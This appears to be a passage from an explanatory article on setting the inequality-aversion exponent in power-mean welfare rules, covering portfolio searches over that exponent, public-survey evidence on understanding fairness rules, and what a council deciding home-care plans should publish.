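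4. If the policy fails this test, the algorithm tries the midpoint. When the policy's score at a is at least √s times the best score at the midpoint, a moves up to the midpoint. Otherwise b moves down to it. The algorithm repeats steps 3 and 4 until the policy passes the test in step 3.
5. The final b becomes the next exponent. If it is 1, the search ends, and otherwise the algorithm returns to step 2.

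For the care plans, the search stops at exponents of −10.4, −1.86 and 0.64, where the best plans are C, B and A respectively, so the portfolio contains all three.

The proof by Kim and colleagues implies that the portfolio never needs more than

1 + 2 ln κ / ln(1/s)

policies, where κ is the largest possible reward divided by the smallest. With κ = 100 and s = 0.9, the limit is 88, however many people the policies affect. The portfolios in their tests were much smaller and never had more than ten policies.

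The method was tested on three problems. In the first, a simulated agency divides disaster aid among 12 clusters of neighbourhoods that differ in income, population density and distance from infrastructure. The second concerns maternal health and uses data from ARMMAN, an Indian nonprofit that sends health information by automated voice message. Its staff can phone only some participants each week, and the policy decides which of 2,100 people to call. In the third, a simulated taxi driver serves four routes and can carry only one passenger at a time.

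The table gives each portfolio's worst result across the exponents tested, as a share of the best score:

| Policies in portfolio | Disaster relief | Maternal health | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.706 | 0.924 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.904 | 0.982 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.937 | 0.982 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.982 | – |
| 5 | 1.000 | 0.994 | – |
| 7 | – | 1.000 | – |
| 8 | – | – | 0.87 |
| 10 | – | – | 0.99 |

Two policies were enough to reach at least 90 percent of the best score in the disaster relief and maternal health tests. That score is the best from a fixed list of candidates, 10,000 for disaster relief and 200 for maternal health, so a policy outside the list might have done better. The taxi results do not rise steadily as the portfolio grows, which Kim and colleagues attribute to randomness in training and the difficulty of finding optimal policies.

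With only two policies, the careful search did little better than choosing exponents at random, which gave 0.890 for disaster relief and 0.941 for maternal health. The advantage was clearer with four policies in the disaster test, where the search reached 0.998 and random exponents 0.888. The search also took more computing, since it had to find the best policy 43 times to build that portfolio. A faster version, which repeatedly splits the range of exponents that seems worst covered, had to find the best policy only four times and reached 0.921.

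A portfolio covers disagreement about p but not about how to treat risk, so somebody has to choose between the power mean of people's expected rewards and the expected value of the power mean before the search begins.

### Who picks from the portfolio

Researchers sometimes present portfolios as a way to avoid choosing the exponent p. In *Provably Small Portfolios for Multiobjective Optimization with Application to Subsidized Facility Location*, Gupta, Moondra and Singh (2025) use portfolios to decide where to open pharmacies in places that lack one. They write that a portfolio helps get around the "choice" of p, so decision makers can focus on locations instead of debating how to model the problem. In *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, Shapira, Xiong and Singh similarly say that people need not commit to "a single, arbitrary definition of social welfare in advance".

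The words "in advance" matter because someone still has to pick a policy. If Persons 2 and 3 pick from the three care plans, they will choose A. If the council picks B, its choice fits a wide range of exponents, whether or not anyone mentions them. Whoever picks from the portfolio now makes the ethical choice that previously fell to whoever set p.

This can still be an improvement. Councillors probably understand hours of care better than exponents, and they can consider facts the formula leaves out, such as Person 1 having just come out of hospital. They can also explain their choice to her in terms she recognises. But if the council publishes only the chosen plan, she learns no more than if it had used a formula and kept the exponent hidden.

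Setting the tolerance is also a judgement, because it determines which options the councillors see. With s = 0.9 the search returns all three care plans, with s = 0.8 only B and C, and with s = 0.75 only B. An engineer who lowered s to save computing time could remove the plan that most residents prefer, or leave the councillors with only one plan.

A tolerance of 90 percent applies to the score, not to each person's result, so it is less strict than it sounds. At p = 0, plan A's score is 91 percent of plan B's, so plan A counts as nearly optimal even though it gives Person 1 only 2 hours instead of 5. The percentage also depends on the zero point. If every utility were 10 points higher, the search with s = 0.9 would return only plan B.

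### Whether people understand the explanations

Experiments on related questions give reason to doubt that a clear sentence is enough to explain the parameter. In *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020) described fairness rules to members of the public and tested whether they could apply them. One rule required an employer to make offers to the same fraction of male and female applicants. In the larger of two online surveys, with 349 people, the average score was 0.53 out of 1. Most questions had only two possible answers, so people who guessed would have scored not far below that.

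People with a university degree scored higher. In the larger survey, people's confidence that they understood the rule was unrelated to their scores, so an agency can't find out whether an explanation worked by asking readers if it was clear. Those who understood a rule better also tended to like it slightly less, so an agency that counts a lack of complaints as consent may be getting fewer complaints because people misunderstand the rule.

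A better check is to ask people to apply the rule to a new case. The council could ask residents whether plan B would still win under the rule if plan A gave Person 1 four hours instead of two. At p = 0 it would not, because plan A would score 7.83 and plan B 6.80.

Layard and Oparina asked 2,068 UK adults how much priority to give people with low life satisfaction. Respondents rated how important it is to raise someone's satisfaction by one point from different levels on a scale of 0 to 10, with the step from 2 to 3 fixed at 100. The median rating was 83 for the step from 3 to 4, 69 for the step from 6 to 7, and 49 for the step from 9 to 10. The answers implied an inequality aversion of 0.48 over life satisfaction. The ratings are easier to discuss than the 0.48 because a reader can object to a particular step.

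They illustrate the ratings with two policies that cost the same. One raises 1,000 people from 2 to 3, and the other raises 1,500 people from 8 to 9. Without weights, the second does more good. With the median ratings of 100 and 50 as weights, the first wins by 100,000 to 75,000. Under their formula, the first wins once aversion exceeds about 0.29.

Of the respondents, 21 percent said the questions made no sense at all to them. Their answers implied an aversion of −0.10, which favours the second policy, while the answers of those who found the questions completely clear implied 0.61, which favours the first. Layard and Oparina suggest that 0.48 may therefore understate the public's real aversion. But people who struggled tended to give every step the same rating, as a convinced utilitarian would. Excluding them would give more influence to educated people, who found the questions clearer.

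A fuller explanation can substantially change people's answers. In *E‐learning and health inequality aversion*, Cookson, Ali and colleagues (2018) asked 59 people in York to choose between two health programmes. One gave 7 more healthy years to the richest fifth of the population and 3 to the poorest fifth. The other gave 3 to the richest and an amount to the poorest that fell from 8 to 2 over a series of questions. Among those who answered on paper, 75.9 percent gave strictly egalitarian answers, meaning that they cared only about the poorest group's gain or would accept smaller gains for one or both groups to reduce inequality. After an animation in which characters with different views debated the choice, the share fell to 20.7 percent.

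Other participants, chosen at random, used a slider that showed how each choice affected total health and inequality. Only 23.3 percent of them gave strictly egalitarian answers, even before seeing the video. But 26.7 percent favoured the richest group, which nobody did on paper. The slider started at the end that favoured the rich, which may have influenced their answers.

The video itself may have been biased, since it called the most egalitarian character a "Socialist" and gave the last and longest speech to a character labelled pragmatic. Cookson and colleagues accept that deciding whether such material educates people or introduces new biases requires a value judgement. The median answer still gave the poorest fifth high priority, with a weight relative to the richest of 7.0 on paper after the video and 2.6 with the slider. An agency that wanted a lower weight could therefore get one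 by choosing the slider.

The explanatory video may also have affected the health survey that produced an ε of 10.95. *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England* reports that an earlier study without such a video found 28.9. That figure implies giving the poorest fifth about 166 times the weight of the richest, compared with 6.9 times for an ε of 10.95. The studies also differed in other ways, so the video may explain only part of the gap.

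*Public preferences for reducing health inequality in the US* warns that people may also respond to the idea of inequality without paying much attention to its size. An explanation should therefore give the number of hours or years at stake, because phrases like "priority for the worst-off" could describe almost any exponent below 1.

People who understand a decision may still think it unfair. *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division* (2025) cites a 2019 experiment in which letting participants change an allocation proposed by software made it seem significantly fairer to them, while explaining the procedure and the outcome did not. For the council, this suggests combining the explanation with a way to object before the plan takes effect. But a decision that seems fair to most people may still treat someone unfairly, and Persons 2 and 3 might use their objections to take hours from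 Person 1.

### What to publish

A public record should let an outsider repeat the calculation and know whom to question about it. For the care plans it could look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Family | Power mean of utilities, with every person counted equally |
| Value | p = 0, so a small gain counts twice as much for someone with half as many hours |
| Utility scale | Hours of home care a week, one point per hour, with no cap or rescaling |
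| Zero point | No home care |
| Reason | The council's view that people with little care should have priority, not a correction for uncertain data |
| Decider | The council's social care committee, with the date of its vote and the procedure for appeals |
| Switching values | Plan A wins above p = 0.33 and plan C below −4.74 |

The council should attach the list of plans and each person's hours, or group averages if individual figures would reveal private information. If it used a portfolio, it should add the tolerance and the name of whoever made the final choice. Most entries can stay the same from one decision to the next, but the council has to recalculate the switching values for each one.

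With this record, Person 1 can test the decision herself. If she expects plan B to give her only 4 hours in practice, she can calculate that it would still score higher than plan A, by 6.32 to 6.21. If she expects only 3.5 hours, plan B's score falls to 6.04, and the council's rule would have selected plan A.
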